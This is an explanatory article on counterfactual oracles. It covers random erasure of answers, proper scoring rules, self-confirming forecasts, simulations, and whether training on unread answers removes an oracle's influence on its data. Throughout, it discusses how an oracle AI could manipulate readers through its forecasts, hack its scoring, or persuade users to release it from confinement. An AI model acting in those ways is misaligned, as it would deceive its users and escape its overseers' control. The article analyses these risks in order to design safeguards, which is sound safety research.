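# Training an oracle only on its unread answers: whether random erasure removes its influence on the training data

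## What a counterfactual oracle is and what random erasure is meant to achieve

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that can do nothing except answer questions. Its appeal is that people could use the knowledge of a very capable system without giving it the power to act. The oracle would estimate a price or forecast an election, and its users would decide what to do about it. A counterfactual oracle is scored only on answers that nobody reads. At random times, a mechanism hides one of its answers from everybody, and only these hidden answers are scored. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) developed the design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* as a way to get useful answers from an oracle that has nothing to gain by manipulating its readers.

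*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that learns from a fixed dataset, so nothing that happens after people read its predictions affects its training. A counterfactual oracle instead keeps learning while people use it, from outcomes in the same world that its answers affect. Randomly hiding answers has to keep those effects out of the training data.

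### Forecasts that change their own outcome

An oracle that only answers questions can still affect the world, because people act on what they read. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the example of a respected question-answering system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors read the forecast and lose confidence in the company, which then goes bankrupt. The company might have survived if nobody had read the forecast. A prediction that helps make itself true when people read it is called a self-confirming prediction (social scientists usually say "self-fulfilling prophecy"). Other forecasts make themselves less accurate. If traders read a forecast of next week's share price, they will trade on it today, and the price may then differ from the forecast.

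*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the problem to a debate among economists and sociologists, from the 1920s to the 1950s, about whether anyone can publicly predict social events. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed in 1954 that a public prediction can remain correct after it is published. For an oracle, the difficulty is more often that several different predictions would each turn out to be correct if announced. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. If the oracle announces 10%, money and effort dwindle and 10% turns out to be right, but 90% would also have turned out to be right if the oracle had announced that instead. Nothing in the question favors either answer, yet the oracle's choice may determine what happens to the company.

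A score for accuracy can favour harmful answers. Bankrupt companies, for example, are easy to predict. *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, an online discussion of the design, retells an example of Armstrong's in which the oracle forecasts a share price of zero, and customers and investors then desert the company. Suppose the best forecast of a healthy company's share price misses by ten dollars, a squared error of 100. The forecast of zero, once people believe it, has a squared error of 0. Training that rewards accuracy would therefore favour the ruinous answer, whether or not the oracle has anything like a plan. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes generalise the worry by arguing that an oracle that scores well by making the world more predictable could do great harm even if it never settles on a self-confirming forecast.

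### One episode, step by step

Armstrong and O'Rourke model a worst case, in which the oracle is an agent that picks whichever answer brings the most reward. They also assume that at least one available answer would get it out of confinement, for instance by persuading its users to release it. Their design hides only a small random share of the answers. Switching the oracle off after every answer and never letting anyone read one would be safe but useless, because the oracle would have no reason to give good answers.

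An episode consists of a question, an answer, and any scoring that follows. For example, the question might be about a company's profit in the coming quarter.

1. The users ask for a quantity that a machine can check later, here the profit in the company's published accounts.
2. The oracle answers, say, 6 million dollars. The answer goes into storage, where nobody can see it yet.
3. A random draw decides what happens to the answer. With a small probability ε it triggers erasure.
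4. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do the users read the answer, and they may do with it what they like.
5. If there is erasure, no person ever reads the answer. An automatic system keeps it, waits for the accounts to come out, compares the two figures and gives the oracle a score. The episode ends there.

An episode is called erased if it takes the fifth step and unerased if it takes the fourth. The oracle must answer before the random draw, so it cannot give one answer to the scoring system and another to its readers.

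*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* explains the effect with a diagram in which arrows stand for causes. For an ordinary oracle, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another from the state of the world to the reward, so an answer can increase the reward by changing the world. In an unerased episode, the second arrow disappears because the reward is always zero. In an erased episode, the first arrow disappears because an unread answer doesn't affect the world. The oracle therefore can't increase its reward by influencing the world in either kind of episode.

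Armstrong and O'Rourke state several of the argument's conditions. The automatic scoring system must be secure against manipulation. The design must also be episodic. *Contest* (2019), a post that offered prize money for good questions to ask an oracle, explains that this means the oracle gets its reward by the end of the episode, nobody asks it anything further before then, and it aims to do well only in that episode.

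### The reward

Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as

R = I_E S(F, o).

Here F is the quantity the oracle is asked about (the profit) and o is its answer. E is the event of erasure, and I_E equals 1 if erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule, a formula that turns the outcome and the answer into a number. A common choice is the negative squared error, S(F, o) = −(F − o)². With erasure, an answer of 6 and a profit of 8 give a reward of −4, but the reward is always 0 without erasure, whatever the answer.

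Averaged over the draw, an answer o therefore earns

ε × (the expected value of S(F, o), given that erasure happens).

The factor ε is the same for every answer, so the best answer is the one with the highest expected score in erased episodes. S is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected outcome, so the best answer is o = E(F | E), the expected profit given erasure. Because nobody reads o in an erased episode, this expected profit does not depend on the oracle's answer, so E(F | E, o) = E(F | E). With an ordinary oracle, the expected profit depends on which answer it gives.

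### What readers learn from an answer

Most of the time people do read the answer, and they then have in hand a forecast about a situation they are not in. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, gives it a plain reading: had we not seen this prediction, this is what would have happened. For warnings that is just what one wants. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks hope that the forecast will prove false, because they will have acted on it. (The same work describes a variant in which erasure occurs only inside the model that the system plans with. The variant needs no real hiding of answers, and so it has no erased episodes to learn from.)

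Heitzig objects that the oracle predicts what would happen if the asker never learned the answer, even though anyone who asks intends to read it. The forecast will therefore be wrong where the outcome depends on what the asker comes to believe. This is a problem for the founder, who wants to know her chances after the investors have heard the forecast. The objection is about whether the answer is useful, and doesn't settle whether the oracle has any reason to manipulate.

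Users also have to make sure that erased episodes produce an outcome worth measuring. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. *Contest* applies the same idea to research funding. The funders commit in advance that, if they do not see the answer, they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare the results. They can then ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat the others.

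### How the oracle learns

Armstrong and O'Rourke mostly describe an oracle that already knows how to maximise its reward, but a real system would have to learn how. In supervised learning, a learner receives examples that each pair an input with a correct output, called a label. The learner produces its own output, a formula measures the gap between that output and the label (the loss), and a training procedure adjusts the learner's internal numbers to reduce the loss. For a counterfactual oracle, the input is the question and the label is the outcome that the automatic system eventually observes. If the score is the negative squared error, the loss is the score with its sign reversed.

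Many systems learn from a fixed set of examples and then stop. In online learning, training continues during use, and the system updates whenever a new label arrives. An oracle that learns online can adapt when the world no longer matches its early examples. Its labels come from a period when people are already reading its answers and acting on them.

The formula gives the learner a reward of zero after an unerased episode. In *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, one participant argued that a stream of these zeros could mislead a learner. Under the negative squared error, zero is also the score of a perfect answer, so a learner that could not tell erased episodes from unerased ones would treat nearly all its answers as perfect. Another participant proposed skipping the update when people have read the answer. Rubi and Johannes describe the training in this cleaner form, in which the oracle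 is updated only on erased episodes, when its answers stay hidden.

This makes labels scarce. With ε at 1%, a thousand questions yield about ten labels, and the users can't read the answers to those ten questions. A larger ε speeds up learning but hides more answers from the users.

### The claim, and two things it could mean

Wei Dai's (2019) title, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the whole arrangement. Combined with Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument about incentives, this description suggests that the losses on erased episodes give an unbiased estimate of an objective that gives the oracle no reason to manipulate anyone.

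An estimate is unbiased if its average over many random draws equals the quantity it estimates. Any single label may be far from the expected outcome, as long as the errors cancel on average. The claim has one part about data, that the labels are right on average, and another about incentives, that training on them never rewards the oracle for influencing people. The part about incentives can hold even if the part about data fails, because an oracle's answers might distort later labels even though no training step rewarded it for doing so.

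We also have to specify which of two targets the oracle is "right on average" about. The single-erasure target is the expected outcome if this one answer goes unread and everything else happens as it otherwise would. The no-answers target is the expected outcome if none of the oracle's answers, past, present or future, were ever read.

For example, an oracle might forecast at the start of each month how much money a small bank will hold at the month's end. Without any forecasts, the figure would stay at 100 million dollars. In January people read a gloomy forecast, and some of them permanently move 20 million to another bank. In February the random draw hides the oracle's answer. If only the February answer goes unread, the bank will hold 80 million at the end of the month. This is the single-erasure target, and it is the figure the automatic system will record. The no-answers target is 100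 million, the amount the bank would hold if nobody had read the January forecast either.

Earlier work comes close to this distinction. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn users not to ask a second oracle a question after the first oracle's answer has been erased. The first oracle might foresee this and forecast E(F | E₁), the outcome when its own answer is hidden, while the users want E(F | E₁, E₂), the outcome when both answers are hidden. Rubi and Johannes contrast a world in which one prediction stays hidden until the question resolves with a world in which the oracle does not exist. The second world differs from ours more than the no-answers target requires, since people without an oracle may try to build one. Rubi and Johannes know of no way to train for it, because a random draw cannot produce a world without oracles.

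Most descriptions of the design do not say which target they mean. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), for example, has the oracle optimise reward in the world "where no one reads the answer", which is unambiguous only if there is one answer. If there is a single oracle and it is only ever asked one question, the two targets are equal. With a series of questions they may differ, and the claim sounds strongest to someone who treats them as the same. The random draw hides one answer, so it supports the single-erasure target, but the assurance that none of the oracle's answers has affected the outcome applies to the no-answers target.

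## The twenty-six companies: an experiment in which the claim holds

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried their design on a simulated economy of 26 companies whose profits respond to published forecasts. As their proof predicts, the oracle learned what each company would earn if nobody read the forecast. Going through this short proof line by line shows which features of the simulated economy it depends on.

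### Scores that reward honest forecasts

Suppose a weather forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance, and her employer pays her in proportion to the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she announces a probability p of rain, her expected pay is proportional to 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p). This grows with p, so she does best to announce 100%. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits the meteorologist Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to find a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. His penalty is (p − y)², where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Under this rule, the forecaster's expected penalty is 0.30 if she announces 100% and 0.21, the lowest possible, if she announces 70%.

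A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the one the forecaster believes, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel treat scores as penalties, while Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat them as rewards. Armstrong and O'Rourke also treat them as rewards, hence the minus sign in −(F − o)².

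Because their oracle gives a single number, they call a score "proper" in the narrower sense that the expected outcome is the best number to give. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls such a score "consistent" for the mean and shows that the choice of score matters. He simulated a volatile asset price and compared a statistician who always forecast the true mean with a pessimist who always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had the lower squared error, 5.07 to 7.61. The pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, because absolute error favours forecasting the median, which for this price is well below the mean.

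Squared error favours the mean for a simple reason. Write m for the expected value of F, and split the error F − o into (F − m) + (m − o). When we square this and take the average, the cross term vanishes, because F − m is zero on average. This leaves

expected score = −Var(F) − (m − o)².

The variance, Var(F), measures how widely the outcome scatters around its mean. If the answer cannot affect the outcome, only the second term depends on o, and that term is largest, at zero, when o = m. For example, if a company will earn either 2 or 10 with equal chances, the best answer is 6, even though it is certain to be wrong. Its expected score is −16, compared with −17 for the answer 5 and −32 for the answer 10.

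Armstrong and O'Rourke give a general recipe for such scores. Take any strictly convex curve g (one that bends upwards everywhere) and set

S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o).

This is the height at F of the tangent to the curve at o. The average score is the height of that tangent at m. A tangent to a convex curve lies below the curve everywhere except where they touch, so the average score is highest when o = m. With g(o) = o², the recipe gives 2oF − o², which is the negative squared error plus F².

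The recipe also covers questions about which outcome is most likely. The oracle names a value x and a probability o, and S_g scores the probability against whether x came true. An honest probability o scores g(o) on average. If g is also increasing, the oracle gets the highest average score by naming the most likely value. With g(o) = o² and three outcomes with chances of 20%, 30% and 50%, honest answers score 0.04, 0.09 and 0.25 on average.

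### Where the proof needs an unread answer

Because of the factor I_E, an answer earns ε times its expected score in erased episodes. With the negative squared error, this comes to

−ε × [Var(F | E, o) + (E(F | E, o) − o)²].

The constant ε does not affect which answer is best, but the answer o still appears in three places. It is the number the oracle reports, and the mean and variance of the outcome are both conditioned on it. Nothing so far rules out an oracle that raises its score by moving the outcome towards its answer or by making the outcome less variable.

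The next step does rule it out. Nobody reads o in an erased episode, so E(F | E, o) = E(F | E), and the oracle can close the gap only by reporting E(F | E). Armstrong and O'Rourke state this equality for the mean alone. That is enough for 2oF − o², whose average depends on the outcome only through its mean. The negative squared error also contains F², so the proof also needs the variance of F to be independent of o. They address this by remarking that the oracle has no influence over the F² term, which is true in an erased episode because nobody reads o.

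The claim would be false for an oracle whose answers people always read. Suppose two forecasts, one of 5 and one of 50, would each come true once published. Under the negative squared error both score 0. Under 2oF − o² the first scores 25 and the second 2,500, so this score would be higher for the forecast that makes the company rich. The two scores differ only by a term in the outcome, so statisticians count them as equivalent, but this holds only while the forecaster cannot change the outcome.

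Most work on scoring rules takes that for granted, as *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption. It proves that for every strictly proper rule there are situations where only one forecast would be accurate once announced, but a different forecast scores better. In one of its simulations, the true chance responds linearly to the forecast. To illustrate with our own numbers, suppose an announcement of 60% would be exactly right, and each further percentage point announced raises the true chance by a quarter of a point. Under Brier's penalty the best announcement is 65%, after which the true chance is 61.25%. The forecaster accepts a small inaccuracy because exaggerating makes the event slightly more predictable. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*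 (Chan, 2022) likewise found that strictly proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world through their predictions.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* makes explicit that erasure removes the oracle's ability to influence the outcome but not its incentive to do so. The safety of the design therefore depends on the equality E(F | E, o) = E(F | E). If the equality fails, using a proper score does not make the design safe.

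### The experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke number their companies from 1 to 26. If nobody sees the forecast, company i earns 26 − i, so the unread profits run from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last. If people do see the forecast, investors and customers respond to it, and the company earns

0.7 × (its unread profit) + 0.6 × (the forecast).

A company that would have earned 6, and for which the oracle forecasts 6, thus earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

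The oracle is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its input is a list of 26 numbers, all zeros except for a 1 that marks the company, and its output is a forecast of that company's profit. The network learns only from erased episodes, and Armstrong and O'Rourke plot its mean squared error against the number of these episodes. The error falls to zero for forecasts that nobody reads but levels off above zero for forecasts that the public reads.

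They show the public error only as a curve, but we can calculate it for a perfect oracle from the coefficients. They don't report this calculation. A perfect oracle forecasts the unread profit u. Once people read this forecast, the company earns 0.7u + 0.6u = 1.3u, so the forecast is too low by 0.3u and the squared error is 0.09u². The mean of u² over the 26 companies is 212.5, so the mean squared error is 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19.1. The largest company has the largest miss, with a forecast of 25 and a profit of 32.5. These errors show the size, in this economy, of the problem Heitzig raises, that a counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world" once somebody has read it.

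The oracle could eliminate its public error by forecasting 1.75u, because the company would then earn 0.7u + 1.05u = 1.75u. The company with an unread profit of 6, for example, would get a forecast of 10.5 and earn 10.5. Each company has one such self-confirming forecast, and an oracle rewarded for accuracy in public would learn these forecasts. In erased episodes they would miss by 0.75u, for a calculated mean squared error of about 120. Training on erased episodes therefore pushes the network away from the self-confirming forecasts, so the persistent public error is a sign that the design is working.

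The experiment is an easy test of the proof. The unread profits contain no randomness, so one erased episode per company reveals everything there is to learn about that company. The network only has to memorise 26 fixed numbers and never has to generalise to a new company. Counting only erased episodes also leaves out the many unerased questions needed to collect them. Each company has only one self-confirming forecast, so an ordinary oracle could not choose between a harmless one and a ruinous one.

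### A world with several self-confirming forecasts

In 2019 Armstrong also simulated a world that does offer such a choice. He wanted to present his oracle designs more simply, as sequence prediction, where a program forecasts the next item in a series. In a separate post answering a question from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, he concluded that the counterfactual design works with a plain sequence predictor and needs no reward function.

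In his simulation the oracle outputs a number x between −5 and 5 at every turn, and then a number y appears. The loss is (x − y)². On average y equals f(x), where

- f(x) = 2x + 2 if x is at most −1,
- f(x) = x + 1 if x lies between −1 and 1,
- f(x) = −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 if x is at least 1.

Two forecasts confirm themselves on average, since f(−2) = −2 and f(4) = 4. The standard deviation of y also depends on the forecast x. It is 0 when x is below −2.5, 1 when x is between −2.5 and 1, and x when x is above 1. The expected loss is therefore 1 at −2 and 16 at 4. Armstrong added one exception, a tiny region around 2.5 where the loss is zero, to represent an answer that tricks the users or hacks the scoring.

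Armstrong first ran what he calls a "deluded" oracle, which ignores its own influence. It starts from a random number and then forecasts the average of all the outcomes so far. The outcomes tend to be higher than the forecast when it is between −2 and 4, which raises the average, and lower when it is below −2, which reduces the average. He ran the program 1,000 times, with 10,000 turns in each run. The forecasts converged to 4 in 69.3% of the runs and stuck at the lower limit of −5 in 30.7%. This split is close to what the starting points alone would give, since 30% of the range lies below −2.

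Neither ending is good. At −5 the outcome is always −8, for a loss of 9. At 4 the forecast is right on average, and the whole loss of 16 comes from volatility that the forecast causes. The oracle did better in its early turns than after it had finished learning. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, this kind of repeated retraining settles on self-confirming forecasts, and that the starting point can determine which one. They suggest that such a system could be safer than one that picks the forecast with the best score, because it does not steer towards any particular outcome, though Armstrong's example shows that it can still reach a bad one.

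An oracle that does exploit its influence gets different results. Armstrong let one version try 101 evenly spaced answers during its first 1,000 turns and then repeat whichever had the lowest average loss. That answer was 2.5, which exploited the oracle's influence, and the oracle gave it for the rest of the run. A version limited to the 11 whole numbers could not answer 2.5. It settled on −2 in about half the runs and −3 in the rest, each with an expected loss of 1.

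The counterfactual oracle uses the same averaging rule as the deluded one. Each turn has a 1/10 chance of erasure, which replaces the published forecast with 0, and the oracle averages only the outcomes of those turns. Since f(0) = 1, the average converges to 1. Armstrong reports that the loss, meaning (x − 1)², goes to zero. The full squared error would level off at 1, because outcomes when the published forecast is 0 have a variance of 1 that no forecast can remove.

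The two averaging oracles differ only in which outcomes they learn from, so comparing them is cleaner than any comparison in the company experiment. The counterfactual oracle also gains nothing from the trick at 2.5, because the trick works only if 2.5 is published, and in an erased turn the public sees 0. The public again gets an inaccurate forecast. A published forecast of 1 leads to an average outcome of 2, so the expected squared error in public is 2. In this world, that is still far below the deluded oracle's 9 or 16, although the training did not aim for accuracy in public.

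When an answer is erased in this simulation, the world responds as it would to a published forecast of 0, so the oracle learns the consequences of that forecast rather than those of publishing no forecast. The proof still holds, because it only requires that what people see in an erased turn does not depend on the oracle's answer.

### What both simulations assume

In both simulated worlds, a forecast affects only the outcome of its own turn. A company that earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6 goes back to an unread profit of 6 the next time anyone asks about it. Armstrong states this premise in a parenthesis, where the outcome is a function of the current forecast, "though not of xₜ₋₁ or preceding xᵢ's". The premise makes the single-erasure target and the no-answers target equal. For company i both are 26 − i, and in Armstrong's world both are 1, if we count the substitute forecast of 0 as no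 answer. The experiments therefore cannot show which of the two targets a counterfactual oracle learns. The two targets differ once earlier forecasts have changed the company.

The program also computes the profit as soon as the oracle has answered, so no second forecast can reach the public while the first is waiting for its score. With a real quarterly profit, there would be three months in which a second forecast could do so.

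Finally, there is only one oracle, and a forecast about one company does not move the profits of the other 25. Armstrong and O'Rourke do allow several questions within one episode, with the reward

R = I_E (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(F_m, o_m)).

Here a single random draw hides all m answers together. In an erased episode nobody reads any of them, so the forecast for one company cannot affect the label for another. Under the formula, a forecast that people have read from a different oracle or a different episode can still affect the label.

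These premises concern the world that produces the labels, but Armstrong adds one about the oracle in a footnote. It has to be episodic, "trying to minimise loss at each output independently". An oracle that minimised its total loss over many turns might use its published forecasts, which are nine in ten, to make later erased turns easier to predict. This wouldn't help it in his simulation, because published forecasts have no later effects there, and his averaging rule doesn't plan anyway. The footnote is meant for more general settings, where published forecasts may have later effects and an oracle's training may lead it to exploit them.

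## Christiano's and Dai's argument from randomly chosen training episodes

Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof is about the best answer in a single episode. A real oracle would learn from a small random sample of many episodes, and people would read its answers in all the others. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, published on Arbital, a former website for technical explanations, Paul Christiano explained why such a sample can represent all the episodes. Wei Dai applied his explanation to oracles. Their argument works for the single-erasure target but not for the no-answers target.

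### Labelling after the learner has decided

Christiano starts from the usual way of building a supervised learning system, in which people collect and label examples, train the system on them and then put it to use. The examples often become less relevant as the world changes, and they may also contain correlations that don't hold elsewhere. For instance, if all the profitable companies in the training data happened to have offices in the capital, the system might treat an address there as a sign of profit.

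The usual remedies are to keep collecting labels while the system is in use, and to make the training examples as similar as possible to the cases it will handle. Ideally, the system would train continuously on a small random subset of those cases, which people would label by hand. Labelling every case this way would cost too much.

What Christiano calls counterfactual oversight also requires the learner to make its decision about a case before a random draw determines whether the case becomes a training example. If people instead labelled every hundredth case, a learner that could count might work carefully on those cases and do something else on the rest. If the learner can't predict the draw, it can't tell which cases will become training examples. Christiano describes this as a "formal guarantee" that there can be no noticeable difference between training data and test data. He concludes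 that a learner that behaves well on the training data must also behave well on the test data.

He considers this stronger than most projects need, and would be surprised if researchers ever really needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to pick their training cases. He is interested in whether supervised learning could still control very powerful systems. If an almost perfectly robust method exists for that extreme case and takes fairly few resources, people will probably find some practical method that works, even if it isn't this one.

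The guarantee applies to average performance, so it is weak against rare failures. A learner that fails disastrously on one case in 10,000 has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 randomly chosen cases without failing.

The argument also needs care when applied to an oracle. In Christiano's scheme, an evaluator rates a randomly selected subset of the learner's decisions. For an oracle, the random draw also determines whether people read the answer, which can change the outcome. The questions and answers are alike in erased and unerased episodes, but the outcomes may differ. In the simulated economy of 26 companies, the error fell to zero in erased episodes but stayed well above zero when forecasts were public. Good behaviour on the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that forecasts will be accurate when people read them.

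### Dai's three characteristics

Christiano's post doesn't mention oracles, and Wei Dai wrote his own post partly to make the connection explicit. Dai points out that "erasure" in Armstrong's design just means selecting the current episode for training. He gives three essential characteristics of a counterfactual oracle in machine learning.

The first characteristic is supervised training, with an automatic system that only measures the distance between the answer and the label. Dai argued that this rules out self-confirming predictions and reward hacking, in which a system gets a good score by exploiting or tampering with the scoring. He later qualified this, after the researcher Alex Turner objected that an oracle might still hack a physical scoring system. The second characteristic is online learning, though Dai warned that an oracle built with current techniques might perform very badly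 while it adjusts to a changed world. The third is random selection of training episodes, for which he quoted Christiano's guarantee.

As part of the first characteristic, Dai makes explicit a condition that people usually take for granted in supervised learning. The oracle must not causally influence whoever or whatever produces the label. People may look at the question while producing the label, but the oracle's answer has to stay in a protected system until it is time to compute the loss.

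Taken literally, Dai's condition requires the no-answers target, but his precaution secures only the single-erasure target. Locking away February's answer doesn't remove the influence of January's, which came from the same oracle and which people have already read.

Labels can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the oracle's answers. One problem Dai leaves open is that a hostile agent, such as an unfriendly government, could gain control of the training data. An oracle that predicts this might give answers that benefit the agent and harm the oracle's users. Choosing training episodes at random doesn't protect against this, because the labels in the chosen episodes would be corrupted too.

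### What the random draw proves

The guarantee has an exact form, which takes a little notation. For one episode, let

- H be everything that has happened before the episode, including all the earlier answers that people read,
- x be the question and o the oracle's answer,
- U be the outcome if this answer goes unread and everything else happens as it otherwise would,
- I be 1 if the draw erases the answer, which has probability ε, and 0 if it does not.

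The proof assumes that, given H, the draw is independent of x, o and U. This is true if nobody can predict the draw and its only effect is to hide the answer. If people notice that an answer is missing and become alarmed, their alarm counts as part of U and doesn't invalidate the proof, because it doesn't depend on what the hidden answer was.

Independence immediately gives

P(x, o | H, I = 1) = P(x, o | H) = P(x, o | H, I = 0).

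Given the same history, erased and unerased episodes have the same distribution of questions and answers, so an oracle cannot give honest answers only in the episodes used for training.

Next, take the squared loss (U − o)². The automatic system observes it only after an erasure. Divide it by ε in those episodes and record a zero in all the others. The average of this record is

E[I(U − o)²/ε | H] = (ε/ε) × E[(U − o)² | H] = E[(U − o)² | H].

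The right-hand side is the expected loss of the answer if it alone were erased. The equation covers every answer, including those that people read, for which nobody observes U. For example, if an answer's loss would be 4 and ε is 1%, the recorded loss is 400 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise, which averages 4.

The result extends to a series of episodes, even though each answer may change the world for the next. In each episode, the gap between the record and the true expected loss averages zero given everything that came before, so the sum of the gaps also averages zero. The gaps form a martingale difference sequence. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, use the same step to analyse learners whose past models have shaped their data.

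An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. In the example, the record for a single answer has a standard deviation of about 40, ten times the loss it estimates. Averaging over 10,000 such answers reduces the standard deviation to 0.4.

The same weighting appears in research on label-efficient prediction, where labels are hard to obtain and a forecaster asks for only some of them. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) studies a version in which the forecaster makes its prediction and a random draw determines whether it sees the outcome. The forecaster then divides each observed loss by the probability of observing it, which may vary from round to round. But the environment fixes the outcome before the forecaster predicts, so the draw affects only what the forecaster learns, whereas an oracle's draw also affects what happens.

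### The history inside the loss

Every line of the proof is conditional on H, and H contains the answers that people have already read. To keep track of them, write θ for the parameters (the oracle's adjustable internal numbers) that produced the history, and θ' for the parameters whose answer we are scoring. For simplicity, suppose the same θ produced all the earlier answers. The expected loss on an erased episode is then

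L(θ', θ) = the expected value of (U − o)², where θ' gives the answer o and θ gave the answers that shaped U.

Because the answer is hidden, the label would have been the same whatever the answer was, so one label is enough to calculate how any other parameters would have scored on that question. This would not work with published answers, since a different answer might have led to a different outcome. For a fixed θ, the erased episodes therefore give an unbiased estimate of L(θ', θ) for every θ'. They provide no estimate of L under a different θ.

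For the bank in the first section, the best hidden February answer is 80 million dollars after the gloomy January forecast and 100 million after a forecast that influenced nobody. Each answer has zero loss in its own history. An oracle with the gloomy history will never receive a label of 100, however many labels it collects. The random draw makes the labels correct on average for the world that the oracle's answers have produced, which is the single-erasure target.

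In principle, random draws could also reveal the no-answers target if they happened to hide every answer. The chance of hiding twelve monthly forecasts in a row is 10⁻²⁴ at ε = 1%, and would be 1 in 4,096 even if ε were one half.

Research on predictions that affect their own outcomes uses nearly the same function. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call it the decoupled performative risk and write its two arguments in the opposite order. They define two senses in which a model can be best. A model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that θ produces, that is, if no θ' makes L(θ', θ) lower than L(θ, θ). A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest L(θ, θ), where each model is evaluated on the data that it would produce.

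Their example is a biased coin. We can adapt it by letting the bias depend on forecasts that people have already read. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% if nobody has read a forecast. A published forecast of 50% has no effect, and each percentage point above 50% raises the chance of heads by 0.2 percentage points. Under the Brier penalty, three different forecasts are each "best" in some sense.

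| Criterion | Forecast | Chance of heads after people have read such forecasts | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-answers target | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

As in the earlier example of the 65% announcement, the forecast with the lowest penalty is an exaggeration, here by nearly seven points. Training on erased episodes leads to a forecast of 75% instead. If people have been reading forecasts of 83.3%, the labels are heads 76.7% of the time, and each update moves the hidden forecast down towards 76.7%. As people read the lower forecasts, the chance of heads falls too, until both settle at 75%.

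These labels are biased by five points relative to the no-answers target of 70%, and collecting more of them won't remove the bias. But no update rewarded the oracle for creating the bias. In a comment under Dai's post, Christiano describes common training methods as "treating episode initial conditions as fixed". In terms of L, such a method improves θ' while holding θ fixed. After the update, the new parameters produce the history for later episodes, but no loss has compared the two histories.

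Farina and Perdomo show that this kind of outcome is very general. Their theorem covers any online learner whose total loss stays close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight, and it allows the data to depend in any way on the entire series of past models. On average, no fixed model would have done appreciably better on the data that the learner's models produced. Perdomo's earlier paper *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one whose optimality nobody can refute from the data it induces. Stability is a modest achievement, since in some worst cases, as Farina and Perdomo note, the stable solutions have the highest performative risk, L(θ, θ), of any model.

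### Regret and policy regret

Learning theory makes the same distinction with two definitions of regret. A learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed alternative, such as the best of N experts whose advice it could have followed. A random share of labels is enough to keep regret low, though it can be higher than with every label. Castro and colleagues cite a lower bound on worst-case regret after n rounds with m labels, which is a constant times n√(ln(N − 1)/m). With m = εn, the bound is 1/√ε times as high as with every label, or ten times as high when ε is 1%. Far fewer labels are enough if regret per round only has to shrink to zero eventually. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005) prove in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* that the number of labels then need only grow slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds.

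These results compare the learner with alternatives on the outcomes that occurred. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that this comparison loses much of its meaning when the world reacts to what the learner does. They propose policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had if it had followed an alternative from the start and the world had reacted to that alternative.

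Two rounds are enough to show that the definitions differ. This example applies their simplest proof to the bank. People read the oracle's January forecast, and the draw hides its February forecast. Each forecast has a loss of 0 if it is accurate enough and 1 otherwise. The January forecast always has a loss of 0. But if it is gloomy, depositors panic and the bank's balance becomes so erratic that every February forecast has a loss of 1. If it is calm, every February forecast has a loss of 0.

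| | January | February | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle, after a gloomy January forecast | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A calm alternative, scored in the oracle's history | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A calm alternative, scored in its own history | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary regret, which compares the first two rows, is 0, and policy regret, which compares the first and last rows, is 1. If the oracle gives the gloomy forecast only with probability p, its ordinary regret is still 0 and its policy regret is p. Each further round of the same kind adds p to policy regret and nothing to ordinary regret.

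Ordinary regret compares L(θ, θ) with L(θ', θ), and policy regret compares L(θ, θ) with L(θ', θ'). Erased episodes provide what is needed to calculate ordinary regret but not policy regret, because the history that θ' would have produced never occurred.

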